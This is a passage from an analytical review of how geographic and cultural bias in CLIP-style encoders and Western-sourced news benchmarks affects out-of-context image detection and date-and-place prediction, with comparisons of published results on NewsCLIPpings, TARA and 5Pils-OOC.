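After the correction, the leading states each accounted for 5% to 7% of the top 500, down from as much as 10%, and the north-eastern states' shares rose to 2% or 3%. Retrieval accuracy fell slightly, with the largest loss, 1.2 points, for a MetaCLIP model on COCO. OpenAI's small CLIP model fell from 56.0% to 55.2% on the same test. Mohsin and colleagues report an average drop of less than 1.5%.

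These figures need checking because the published tables contain errors. Two models have identical retrieval scores on all three datasets, and some bias measures that cannot go below zero are reported to fall by more than 300%. For three models, top-5 accuracy on standard benchmarks is about 10% lower after the correction, but top-1 accuracy is unchanged.

The team also simulated a hiring tool that labels faces as "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate". With OpenAI's small CLIP model, the correction raised accuracy on faces from Nagaland from 23.5% to 100%. But the reported results include only Indian faces, so a model that labelled everyone Indian would also score 100%, and the last step of the correction moves embeddings towards the "Indian" label.

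An improvement on one test may also not carry over to others. *From Global to Local* (2025) measured social bias in CLIP models before and after training them for tasks such as captioning, and found that the amount of bias depended on the data used to measure it.

In news work, the correction could stop a tool from treating a politician from Nagaland as a foreigner. But it also removes information that separates Indian from Pakistani and Chinese people in the embeddings, and a tool may need related information to tell a protest in Delhi from one in Lahore. Mohsin and colleagues tested cropped faces, so they did not measure whether the correction would make such scenes harder to locate.

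### Changing the language model

When a CLIP-style encoder supplies images to a multimodal language model, some of the bias may come from the language model. To find out how much, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, attached two language models to the same encoder. They measured bias as

$$\text{bias ratio}=\frac{\text{score on the Western split}}{\text{score on the East Asian split}}$$

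A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the model scores twice as high on the Western split. "Western" here means North America and Western Europe, though some comparisons use only English-speaking countries and China. The ratio can fall because the Western score drops, so it is best read alongside both scores.

The fixed encoder was the large version of OpenAI's CLIP. The team followed the training method in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open multimodal model LLaVA. This method keeps the encoder's weights frozen throughout. The language models were Llama 2, whose training text was 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, and Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mix of the two languages. Each had seven billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens (pieces of words).

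Ananthram and colleagues tested the combinations on household items from Dollar Street, multiple-choice questions about photographs, and the emotions that paintings evoke. The table gives accuracy in percent for models prompted in the same language used in their image training. For household items and questions, it compares English-speaking countries with China.

| Task | Language model | West, English prompt | East Asia, English prompt | Ratio | West, Chinese prompt | East Asia, Chinese prompt | Ratio |
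|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household items | Llama 2 | 81.2 | 72.1 | 1.13 | 60.8 | 52.9 | 1.15 |
| Household items | Baichuan 2 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 1.07 | 69.7 | 58.5 | 1.19 |
| Questions | Llama 2 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 1.48 | 51.0 | 34.1 | 1.50 |
| Questions | Baichuan 2 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 1.45 | 55.5 | 47.6 | 1.17 |
| Emotions in art | Llama 2 | 29.2 | 13.3 | 2.20 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 1.82 |
| Emotions in art | Baichuan 2 | 29.1 | 14.7 | 1.98 | 36.7 | 31.8 | 1.16 |

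The language model mattered most for art. The two splits contain English and Chinese speakers' labels for the same paintings, mostly by Western artists, and the ratio compares how well the model predicts each group's feelings. This is good evidence that language models learn cultural attitudes from text, but it has little to do with whether an encoder recognizes a place.

On the questions, changing the language model made a significant difference only with Chinese prompts. That result was borderline ($p=0.044$) and was not significant when the team included more countries ($p=0.218$). The Western and Chinese questions also came from different datasets, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. The Western photographs came from COCO, and LLaVA's training also used COCO images, which may have raised the Western score further.

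Switching to Chinese prompts lowered Baichuan 2's ratio on the questions from 1.45 to 1.17. Only about half of that drop came from better performance on Chinese questions, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points. The rest came from a 6.5-point fall in accuracy on Western questions. For household items, Chinese prompts made Baichuan 2's ratio significantly worse. With existing multimodal models, they lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

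A newsroom can easily try prompting in the local language, but Ananthram and colleagues' results suggest that this helps most when the language model has trained on a lot of text in that language. Nepali and Amharic have far less text online than Chinese. Local-language prompting also does nothing for detectors that compare CLIP embeddings without a language model, and Ananthram and colleagues did not test whether models could identify news events or named people.

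### The encoder's own share

Because the encoder stayed the same, any change in the ratio after swapping language models must come from the language model or from how it uses the encoder's output. The remaining bias may come from the encoder, but it may also be a bias that both language models share, or the East Asian pictures may be harder. On Dollar Street, changing the language model had no significant effect, as we would expect if the gap came from the encoder. But the gap could also come from household income, which affects accuracy on this dataset, because the Chinese homes in it may be poorer than the American ones.

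*VIGNETTE* (2025) compared the choices that Llama 3.2, a multimodal language model, made about people when it was given pictures and when it was not. With pictures, the model chose British, Scottish and other European identities more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani ones less often. The paper attributes this shift to the vision encoder, but adding pictures also brings in the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, and these could have contributed. The test also measured judgments about people, not recognition of where a photograph was taken.

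A more direct test would keep the language model fixed and change the encoder. Yang and colleagues have already trained 70 encoders with each of three language models, so testing those combinations on pictures from many countries would show how much the gap depends on the encoder.

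## What the news benchmarks are made of

Changing the encoder while keeping the rest of a system fixed measures its effect only on the pictures in the test. For news tasks, most of those pictures come from a few American and British newsrooms, and a benchmark can depend on Western news in three ways:

- The test photographs come from Western newspapers.
- The correct answers are captions written in Western newsrooms, so a system scores well by naming what those journalists named.
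- The archive a system searches for evidence is Western, so the system can find an event only if a Western newspaper covered it.

A benchmark can be Western in one of these ways but not the others. The photographs in 5Pils-OOC come more often from India and East Africa, but NewsRECON searches an American newspaper for their dates and places. Tonglet and colleagues chose *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* because they knew of no other outlets with free and comprehensive access for software. They used the *Guardian* articles only for training, so the test archive comes entirely from *The New York Times*. If that paper did not cover a flood in Sylhet, even a perfect encoder could not find an article about it.

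When Tonglet and colleagues kept only a random third of the articles in the archive, their combined score for date and place on *New York Times* photographs fell only slightly, from 55.6% to 54.4%. But a random third covers roughly the same mix of countries as the whole archive, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of adding a Bangladeshi newspaper.

### The main datasets

VisualNews, the largest of the main collections, contains 1,080,595 captioned photographs from *The Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Visual News*, 2020). *The Guardian* supplied 56% of them and the BBC 18%, so the collection draws more on British outlets than American ones.

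These outlets differ a lot. Liu and colleagues trained a simple captioning model on 100,000 examples from one outlet at a time and tested it on the others. They used CIDEr, which scores how much wording a caption shares with the journalist's and gives extra weight to rare words. The model trained on *USA Today* scored 3.7 on *USA Today* captions. It scored lower on *The Guardian*'s, at 1.3 in the study's results table and 0.6 in its text. All these scores are very low because the model was not designed for news, and moving between the BBC and *The Guardian* did not always lower them. Still, if two English-language newspapers can differ this much, part of any drop on a Kenyan newspaper may come from its caption style rather than the encoder.

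TARA tests whether a system can tell when and where a news photograph was taken. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *There's a Time and Place for Reasoning Beyond the Image*, built it from *New York Times* articles published between January 2010 and May 2021. They kept a photograph only if its caption named exactly one date and one place, and the place was consistent with the article's location data. This left 15,429 images, including 1,571 in the test set. Most of the images come from North America, Asia and Europe, which the team thinks may be because they used this newspaper.

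Crowd workers judged whether anyone, such as a local person, could guess the time and place of the test images without searching online, and the team removed a label if most workers thought nobody could. Such judgments depend on what the workers know. Fu and colleagues point out that an English-speaking American may find Times Square easier to place than a protest in Punjab, while the reverse may hold for an Indian who speaks Hindi but not English. If most of the workers were American, the check probably removed labels from foreign scenes that local people would have recognized.

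The human score for TARA has a similar weakness. It comes from one expert and 30 photographs of very well-known events, which the team chose partly because the expert would probably know them. The reported gap of about 70 points between people and models therefore applies to famous events, and could be much smaller for a local story from Malawi.

TARA is still in use: *PuzzleGPT* (2025) and *GETReason* (2025) both report results on it, and in 2026 the best combination of NewsRECON and a multimodal language model named the exact place for 35.5% of its test photographs. WikiTiLo, introduced in *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (2023), is a more balanced alternative, with 6,296 images from 30 countries. Its builders chose pictures from Wikimedia Commons whose place and period people could recognize from clues such as architecture, costume or language. This selection probably favours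 typical-looking scenes, and many news photographs have no such clues.

Two further datasets are for news captioning. Biten, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images*, collected GoodNews from eight years of *The New York Times*. Tran, Mathews and Xie (2020), in *Transform and Tell*, found that many GoodNews articles lacked their opening paragraphs, some were not in English, and some pictures came from a sidebar recommending other stories. Their replacement, NYTimes800k, fixes these problems but uses the same newspaper.

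The table compares the four collections with NewsCLIPpings, a test for out-of-context images that uses VisualNews photographs.

| Dataset | Outlets | Size | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualNews | *The Guardian*, BBC, *USA Today*, *The Washington Post* | 1,080,595 images | The published caption |
| NewsCLIPpings | The same four | 988,283 image-caption pairs (85,360 in the balanced version) | Whether the image and caption belong together |
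| TARA | *The New York Times*, 2010–2021 | 15,429 images | Date and place, taken from the caption and article |
| GoodNews | *The New York Times*, 2010–2018 | About 466,000 images | The published caption |
| NYTimes800k | *The New York Times*, 2005–2019 | 792,971 images | The published caption |

Three of the five datasets draw on the same newspaper in overlapping years, so good results on all three are weaker evidence than good results on three unrelated tests. CLIP may also have trained on some of the photographs, since they were on the public web before its release. For this reason, Fu and colleagues chose their 30 famous photographs from events after January 2021, when CLIP came out. Any advantage from having trained on the test photographs would probably be larger for *The New York Times* than for a paper in Kathmandu, because CLIP-filtering keeps more pairs from well-known American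 and British news sites.

### How NewsCLIPpings makes a false pair

A system can easily spot a mismatch between a caption and a random photograph. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) gave CLIP a news caption, the right photograph and four random ones, and CLIP ranked the right one first 97.4% of the time. They therefore looked for wrong photographs that could plausibly fit the caption.

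1. They take a real caption with its photograph from VisualNews and search the collection for another photograph to replace it.
2. To avoid accidental true matches, the two photographs must be at least 30 days apart, and their captions must have no names in common. The exception is a search for another picture of the same person.
3. One of four methods picks the replacement. The first takes the photograph whose CLIP embedding is closest to the caption. The second takes the photograph whose own caption is closest to the original one, again according to CLIP. The third finds the same person in a different setting, and the fourth finds a similar-looking scene with the help of a network trained to recognize places.
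4. A final filter, which also uses CLIP, removes many of the false pairs that are too easy.

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the first method picked a photo of a flood in New York, the second a photo of the president of a Japanese company, and the fourth a photo of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The Chile photo is the closest of the three to real misinformation, in which people often present pictures of one disaster as pictures of another.

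Every caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a false one, so a system that reads only the captions can do no better than chance. In the full dataset, about 87% of the false photographs were chosen using CLIP embeddings. The balanced version takes equal numbers from each of the four selection methods, which lowers that share to half.

The filter compares each caption's similarity score with the true photograph to its score with the false one. If the true photograph scores 0.30 and the false one 0.31, CLIP alone would choose the wrong photograph. If the false one scores 0.22 instead, CLIP would choose correctly by a margin of 0.08. Luo and colleagues removed the pairs with the largest margins until CLIP was right for exactly half of the remaining captions.

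### Using CLIP both to build and to solve the test

The filter fixes CLIP's score at 50% before any training on the dataset, so that score doesn't measure how well CLIP handles news. After further training on the balanced version, the CLIP model used for filtering reached 60.2%. Two CLIP models with a different type of image network, which were not used for filtering, reached 61.6% and 66.0%. They may have scored higher partly because the test was built around the first model's mistakes rather than theirs, but the 66.0% model also has a larger network than the 61.6% one. All three learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, so they probably share many weaknesses, and the filter may have made the test harder for all of them.

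The filter may also have changed the mix of countries. It removes the captions that CLIP matches most easily, such as those naming a famous person or landmark. If CLIP recognizes more famous people and places in the West, the filter removes more of these Western examples and leaves a harder set of Western photographs. NewsCLIPpings could then understate the difference between regions. Researchers could test this conjecture by using the location data in VisualNews to compare countries before and after filtering.

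Later work made CLIP even more central to this test. *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation* (Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists four detectors that other teams tested on NewsCLIPpings after 2021, and all four use CLIP. The paper's own method also adds a synthetic picture for every caption, made by an image generator that contains CLIP's text encoder. A poor CLIP embedding of a Nepali politician's name can affect which false photograph the builders chose, whether the pair survived the filter, and what the detector decides, all of which contribute to the final score.

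People find the test hard too. Luo and colleagues showed crowd workers a balanced set of 200 examples and didn't let them search the web. The workers averaged 65.6% accuracy, while a CLIP model trained on the full dataset got 66.5%. The workers recognized 96.2% of the true pairs but only 35.0% of the false ones. Their accuracy was 76.0% when they felt they didn't need a search engine and 58.9% when they felt they did. Familiarity with the news seems to help people a lot, so a worker in Kathmandu might do worse on these British and American captions but better on Nepali ones.

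Luo and colleagues expect their NewsCLIPpings results "to primarily apply to Western news in the English language". They add that the dataset largely focuses on events and people from countries like the US and the UK, along with world news. A high score on NewsCLIPpings is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on non-Western or non-English news.

### Published captions as correct answers

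GoodNews has one reference caption per photograph, written by a journalist for readers of *The New York Times*. For a picture of a market in Nairobi, that caption may name only the city, while a Kenyan paper would name the market. A system that names the market could score lower for being more specific.

Spelling causes a similar problem. To measure how well a system names people and places, Tran and colleagues count exact matches with the journalist's text. *The New York Times* wrote "el-Qaddafi" for the Libyan leader whom *The Guardian* calls "Gaddafi", so a system using the British spelling would get no credit. This affects names from Arabic or Amharic more than names like Obama, which have one standard English spelling. TARA's place labels follow no fixed format, and *PuzzleGPT* describes exact matching on them as unreliable.

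Captioning scores are also a weak measure of the image encoder, because the system uses the article text as well as the photograph. Tran and colleagues' basic model scored 33.9 CIDEr on NYTimes800k without the photograph and 40.3 with it. Giving a later version the text nearest the photograph, instead of the start of the article, raised its score from 45.1 to 52.8, a slightly larger gain than the photograph had brought. These models used older image networks, and a CLIP-style encoder might contribute more. But if a captioning system does worse on Ethiopian news, the article text is at least as likely a cause as the encoder.

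### CLIPScore: rating captions without a correct answer

One way to avoid relying on a journalist's caption is to let CLIP judge how well a caption fits the picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the following measure, where $v$ is the embedding of the image and $c$ that of the caption:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

This is the ordinary similarity score, with negative values set to zero. In practice similarity rarely goes above about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the results from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.28 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.70. Multiplying does not change which caption ranks higher.

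CLIPScore works well for literal descriptions. On a standard set of everyday photographs, its scores matched expert ratings more closely than those of older measures that compare a caption with several human-written ones. News captions were much harder to score. Hessel and colleagues tested the measures on 2,100 comparisons that Biten and colleagues had collected, in which people chose the better of two machine-written captions for one of 106 *New York Times* photographs. The table shows how often each measure gave the higher score to the caption people chose.

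| Measure | Agreement with people | Compares the caption with |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 93% | The journalist's caption |
| BLEU-4 | 91% | The journalist's caption |
| CLIPScore | 65% | The photograph |
| Random choice | 50% | Nothing |

CLIPScore did well when the image alone was enough to judge the caption, as with a photograph of Muhammad Ali boxing, but badly when the caption gave facts the image didn't show. For a photograph of a room, it scored "The dining room at Elle Decor" above a caption mentioning the Junior League of New York. The newspaper had printed the picture because the room was in a Manhattan home on a tour organized by the Junior League.

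The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIPScore, because people were asked to choose the caption closer to the journalist's, which is almost exactly what METEOR and BLEU-4 measure. METEOR's 93% therefore shows that it is good at detecting resemblance to a *New York Times* caption, and a caption can be true without resembling it. Even so, CLIPScore's 65% is low, and Hessel and colleagues advise against rating news captions without a reference caption.

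CLIPScore has a further problem with photographs from outside the West, because it may share the faults of the captioning system it scores. If CLIP does not connect a Kenyan minister's face with her name, a caption with the right name may score no higher than one with the wrong name. A captioning system built on the same encoder might also get her name wrong, and CLIPScore would not reveal the mistake. The measure is nevertheless spreading beyond English, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) studies its use for captions in several languages.

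*Assessing News Thumbnail Representativeness* (Yoon, Yoon and Park, 2024) introduces NewsTT, a dataset of 1,000 preview pictures from online news. The task is to decide whether each picture shows a person or group that the article is about. The paper's method also uses CLIP similarity, labelling a picture as a match if its similarity to the text is above a fixed threshold. Slightly lower scores for pictures of African politicians would therefore lead to more errors.

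### When people in different regions disagree

Researchers usually check automatic measures against human judgments, but these may depend on where the judges live. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. The images showed six common things, including cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Some were photographs from GeoDE, and others came from two image generators.

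For part of the study, one person from each region looked at each picture and said which regions had similar objects and backgrounds. Hall and colleagues compared these answers with CLIPScore. They found that CLIPScore, with a suitable threshold, was highly reliable for deciding whether a picture contained an object, such as a storefront, but generally unreliable for judging whether the picture represented a region, such as Southeast Asia.

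People in different regions also disagreed with one another, for example about whether exaggerated, stereotypical pictures represented a place. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend asking people both inside and outside a region, and reporting their disagreement instead of taking a majority vote.

None of these pictures came from the news, and judging whether a scene is typical of Africa is different from checking whether it shows Nairobi. But the finding gives some reason to doubt CLIPScore on news captions, where the place is often the most important detail. It also suggests that the crowd workers who checked TARA might have kept a different set of photographs if more of the workers had come from the places shown.

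### What a high average can hide

Suppose that 95% of the photographs in a test are Western and 5% come from elsewhere. A detector gets 92% of the Western photographs right and 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95\times 92\%+0.05\times 60\%=87.4\%+3.0\%=90.4\%$$

If the detector did equally well everywhere, it would score 92%. The 32-point gap between the two groups lowers the overall score by only 1.6 points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance or a few difficult pictures. With two possible answers, 60% is only ten points better than guessing.

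A detector can also have higher overall accuracy but do worse on non-Western photographs. A second detector with 93% accuracy on Western photographs and 50% on the rest would score about 90.9% overall and rank above the first, even though 50% is no better than guessing. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the worse detector for a newsroom in Dhaka.

Reporting Western and non-Western results separately would show the gap, but results from small groups are uncertain. The balanced version of NewsCLIPpings has 7,264 test pairs. If 5% of them, about 363, were non-Western, a measured accuracy of 60% on those pairs would have a margin of error of about five points. In a test the size of TARA's, with about 79 non-Western photographs, the margin would be about eleven points.

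The 95% and 5% shares are invented for the example, and the real shares depend on whether "Western" refers to the outlet or the place shown. All the photographs in TARA come from Western outlets, but many show non-Western places, since Asia is one of its three main continents. If 40% of the photographs were non-Western and the two accuracies stayed the same, the overall score would fall to 79.2%, and the problem would be much easier to notice.

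Splitting TARA's results by continent would also have an advantage over testing on foreign newspapers, because all the photographs come from one newspaper with one style of caption. A gap in results between New York and Nairobi could not come from a change of newspaper. But the test would include only the Kenyan events that *The New York Times* chose to illustrate, and probably few of the local stories that Kenyan fact-checkers deal with.

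## Transfer tests on news from other regions

A transfer test runs a system built for one kind of news on another kind without retraining it. In February 2025, Tonglet and colleagues ran several detectors on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 photographs that fact-checkers at Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan had investigated. Most of the photographs show South Asia or East Africa. Each has a false caption, which is a claim the fact-checkers debunked, and an accurate one, which GPT-4 wrote from their findings. Random guessing would score 50% on the resulting 1,248 image-caption pairs.

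The table compares results on 5Pils-OOC, in the last two columns, with those on NewsCLIPpings, whose false pairs are artificially mismatched images and captions from Western news. All figures are percentages.

| System | NewsCLIPpings accuracy | 5Pils-OOC accuracy | Accurate captions accepted | False captions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 46.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| AITR | 93.5 | 52.6 | 81.4 | 23.9 |
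| SNIFFER | 88.4 | 56.3 | 86.4 | 26.1 |
| COVE with DeBERTa | 87.9 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 65.9 |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7 | 58.2 | 33.0 | 83.3 |

RED-DOT and AITR use CLIP embeddings, and SNIFFER uses a multimodal language model trained further on NewsCLIPpings. In its last step, COVE compares the caption with the context it has predicted, using either Llama 3 without further training or DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on 5,000 NewsCLIPpings examples.

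With 1,248 pairs, a score within about three points of 50% is hard to tell from guessing. AITR falls inside that range and RED-DOT falls just below it. AITR flagged 23.9% of the false captions but also 18.6% of the accurate ones, so its answers depended little on whether a caption was true. COVE with Llama 3 scored highest, but only eight points above guessing, and it made the opposite error to AITR, rejecting two-thirds of the accurate captions.

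### Why COVE rejects accurate captions

In COVE's last step, Llama 3 decides whether a list of predicted facts about the photograph supports the caption, without receiving the photograph itself. The table shows how good those predictions were on the two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The date and location scores fall as the prediction gets further from the truth in years or kilometres. The score for people measures how many of the right names appear, and the other scores measure how much wording the prediction shares with the correct answer.

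| Predicted fact | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Date | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Location | 51.6 | 28.9 |
| Motivation for taking the picture | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| People | 49.0 | 20.5 |
| Things | 10.9 | 7.2 |
| Event | 22.4 | 9.4 |

Date prediction suffered most, and the accurate captions in 5Pils-OOC depend heavily on dates. GPT-4 wrote each caption by combining the motivation for the picture with its date, its location or both. If COVE finds no date, or the wrong town, Llama 3 lacks evidence for part of a true caption. It may then answer "unknown, probably out-of-context", which counts as a rejection. Overall, it rejected 67.0% of the accurate captions and 83.3% of the false ones, so much of its success with false captions comes from rejecting captions in general.

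COVE also has a shortcut that helps with newspaper captions. It accepts a caption without using Llama 3 if the same sentence appears on a web page with the photograph, or if a search for the caption returns a nearly identical picture. A published BBC caption can easily pass the first check, but a sentence that GPT-4 has just written almost never will. Turning these rules off had a modest effect on a sample of NewsCLIPpings, lowering the share of accurate captions accepted from 86.8% to 80.2%.

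Giving Llama 3 the true context instead of the predicted one raised its accuracy on 5Pils-OOC from 58.2% to 95.9%. It then accepted 99.7% of the accurate captions, but this figure is partly circular because GPT-4 had written those captions from the same facts. It also detected 92.1% of the false captions, which is better evidence because those came from real claims. Llama 3 therefore compares captions with context well for these photographs, and COVE's main difficulty is finding the context.

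Given the true context, DeBERTa detected 88.9% of the false captions in NewsCLIPpings but only 61.4% in 5Pils-OOC. DeBERTa processes only text, so an image encoder can't have caused this 27.5-point drop. Tonglet and colleagues suspect that DeBERTa's training on artificial mismatches caused it. Llama 3, which had no such training, lost only one point.

### Real mismatches and learned shortcuts

If detectors struggle with real misinformation everywhere, part of the drop is unrelated to South Asia or East Africa. VERITE, a set of 1,000 image-caption pairs from fact-checks, can be used to estimate that part. In *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) compared the locations in several fact-checking datasets and found that VERITE leans towards Western places, while 5Pils, the larger collection behind 5Pils-OOC, covers mostly Asian and African ones.

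Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (*Similarity over Factuality*, 2024) trained AITR and RED-DOT on NewsCLIPpings and tested them on VERITE's truthful and out-of-context pairs. AITR's score fell 11 points, from 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings to 82.7% on VERITE, and RED-DOT's fell 13 points, from 90.3% to 76.9%. On 5Pils-OOC, the losses were 41 and 44 points. The VERITE losses are probably a little too small, because the team used part of VERITE to choose the best version of each model. When they chose AITR's settings using only NewsCLIPpings, it scored 81.0% on VERITE.

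The other 30 points cannot be attributed to region alone, because VERITE is also easier in other ways. Its out-of-context pairs, much like those in NewsCLIPpings, combine a photograph with an otherwise true text about something else. Many false captions in 5Pils-OOC are probably closer to what VERITE calls miscaptioned images, where someone has changed a name, date or place. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that detectors do worse on those. According to Geng and colleagues, VERITE's web evidence can also give away the answer, for example by including a fact-checker's article, while 5Pils-OOC leaves such pages out.

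The detectors' high scores on NewsCLIPpings come partly from a shortcut. A search engine given a BBC photograph or its caption often finds the original article, because the BBC is widely indexed. In one example from Papadopoulos and colleagues, a true pair had a similarity of 0.907 between its photograph and the one found online, and 0.597 between its caption and the text found online. A false pair had much lower scores. A detector can therefore learn to label a pair true when it closely matches what the search finds, without checking any facts.

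To measure how far this shortcut goes, the team gave a small neural network only six CLIP similarity scores among the photograph, the caption, and the best picture and text from the web. It reached 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, about the same as RED-DOT. Another simple classifier, a random forest, still did well after training on 710 examples, 1% of the training set, so the shortcut is unlikely to involve much knowledge of the news.

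The same rule can easily fail on 5Pils-OOC. GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions, so no web page contains them word for word, and a true pair may lack a close textual match. A viral false caption may have a very close match, because a search for it can return the same photograph. This would help explain why AITR missed three-quarters of the false captions. Tonglet and colleagues also report that AITR and RED-DOT labeled every example that had captions from the web "out of context". AITR flagged just 21% of all pairs, so this can be true for AITR only if few examples had web captions.

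### Thinner web evidence

For NewsCLIPpings, the detectors used the captions of web pictures as text evidence. For 5Pils-OOC, they used page titles because few pages had captions. Some of these titles were in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi or Telugu, but OpenAI's CLIP, which RED-DOT and AITR use to embed the text, was trained on English captions. Reverse image search found no pages for 172 of the 624 photographs.

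Missing web evidence can sharply lower scores even on Western news. When Tonglet and colleagues removed all web search results from COVE on a sample of NewsCLIPpings, the date score dropped from 48.2 to 8.8, people from 53.0 to 27.5 and event from 22.2 to 8.5. These are close to COVE's scores of 7.0, 20.5 and 9.4 on 5Pils-OOC, where it did have web results. The location score dropped to 11.8, well below the 28.9 on 5Pils-OOC, but locations may be easier to guess in 5Pils-OOC because it draws heavily on a few countries.

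Encoder bias may not be the cause of COVE's poor predictions for Indian and Ethiopian photographs. Photographs from London or Washington could score about as low if they also lacked useful web pages. The shortage of pages is itself a geographic inequality, but a better encoder would not fix it.

Missing evidence explains less of the drop in the final verdicts. Without web results, COVE with Llama 3 still reached 76.8% on the NewsCLIPpings sample and accepted 71.1% of the accurate captions, compared with 33.0% on 5Pils-OOC. This is probably because NewsCLIPpings is easier. Its mismatched photographs come from unrelated stories, so a rough idea of the scene is often enough to judge a caption, while checking a claim about which flood a picture shows requires the date or the town.

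A further experiment suggests that COVE gained little from the web results on 5Pils-OOC. When the team kept only pages from eleven trusted outlets, ten of them Western, accuracy fell by just 2.3 points.

### Captions written by GPT-4 and poorer photographs

GPT-4's accurate captions differ in style from real ones, which could cause errors in detectors trained on newspaper captions. This can't be the main problem for AITR and SNIFFER, because they labeled more than 80% of GPT-4's captions as accurate and made most of their errors on the false captions, which GPT-4 did not write. It is a more likely problem for COVE with Llama 3, because GPT-4's captions focus on the dates and places that COVE handles worst.

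Geng and colleagues tested the effect of generated captions on a larger collection of fact-checks. They measured how well two multimodal language models judged English claims, first on the original claims and then after replacing some of the false ones with true claims written by GPT-4o. The models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed claims and false alarms, changed by no more than 3 points. This is reassuring for multimodal language models in general, but neither model had trained on NewsCLIPpings, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect on RED-DOT. The generated claims were longer, averaging 109 characters against 77, and the authors advise against training on them.

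Poorer photograph quality is the explanation with the least evidence for or against it. Tonglet and colleagues say that the pictures in NewsCLIPpings are of higher quality, but they don't measure the effect. Shrinking and recompressing the NewsCLIPpings photographs to match those in 5Pils-OOC would be an easy way to test it. Image detail affects these encoders' performance, but higher resolution improved SigLIP 2's landmark recognition by only about five points. Lost detail might lower a detector's score by a similar amount, but it is unlikely to lower it by forty.

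### What remains for the encoder

The drop on 5Pils-OOC can't be attributed to cultural bias alone, because the new test differs from the old one in the kind of falsehood, the source of the accurate captions, the web evidence and the photographs, as well as in region. An accuracy near 50% also can't fall much further. If the shortcut alone is enough to reduce AITR to guessing, a biased encoder could add to its problems without lowering the score, and an unbiased one might not raise it. We therefore can't tell how many of the 41 points are due to CLIP.

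COVE still provides some direct evidence against the encoder. The Wikipedia entries that CLIP found for African and South Asian scenes were often irrelevant, a problem that did not appear in a sample of NewsCLIPpings. But these errors affect only one of COVE's several sources of evidence.

Comparisons that change only the encoder have so far covered just Western news. Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE with three encoders on NewsCLIPpings. The larger CLIP model and SigLIP had the same accuracy, and a smaller CLIP model was one point worse. Running the same comparison on 5Pils-OOC with an encoder trained on worldwide data, such as Meta CLIP 2, would show whether the choice of encoder matters more on that dataset.

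### NewsRECON: finding the date and place from an archive

NewsRECON avoids some of these problems because it predicts a date and a place instead of judging a caption, and it searches a news archive with CLIP instead of using reverse image search. For the test on 5Pils-OOC, the archive held 77,538 articles from *The New York Times*.

In 2026, Tonglet and colleagues reported a combined date-and-place score of 54.1 on TARA, whose photographs come from *The New York Times*, and 38.7 on 5Pils-OOC. The score averages a date part and a location part. For a prediction $d$ kilometres from the true location, the location part is

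$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{1000}\right)$$

A guess 250 km off gets 0.75. Guessing Nairobi for a photograph from Addis Ababa, about 1,160 km away, gets zero. The date part also gives partial credit, for example for naming the right decade, so a score of 54.1 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. On TARA, NewsRECON named the exact place for 30.0% of the photographs and the exact date for 3.2%.

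The team attributes the 15-point drop to differences in time, geography and style. Time seems the least likely cause. The training photographs end in 2021, but the score on the 75 photographs in 5Pils-OOC from 2022 and 2023 was 41.4, slightly higher than on the dataset as a whole. The effects of geography and style are harder to separate because 5Pils-OOC differs from the training data in both. The American archive is a further handicap.

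The team compared continents within TARA, which avoids the change of newspaper, but left out South America and Oceania because they had too few photographs. Date scores were fairly stable across continents, while location scores varied by more than 30 points in some periods. North America had the lowest location scores, the opposite of what a simple preference for Western scenes would produce.

Tonglet and colleagues attribute the low North American score to the detail of the labels, since many New York photographs are labelled with a neighbourhood while Asian ones are often labelled with only a city or country. This is only partly convincing, because the score depends on distance, and answering "New York City" instead of "Brooklyn" should lower it by about one point out of 100. Broader answers, such as a state or the whole country, would lower it much more. Whatever the reason, differences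 in labelling can outweigh any regional bias in the encoder, even within one newspaper.

NewsRECON's articles also help multimodal language models. The team gave five small open models the three best-matching articles along with each TARA photograph. The table shows the combined score with and without the articles.

| Model | Photograph only | With articles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.4 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
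| Molmo2-8B | 41.9 | 55.8 | 13.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.9 | 57.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8 | 59.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.9 | 59.4 | 4.5 |

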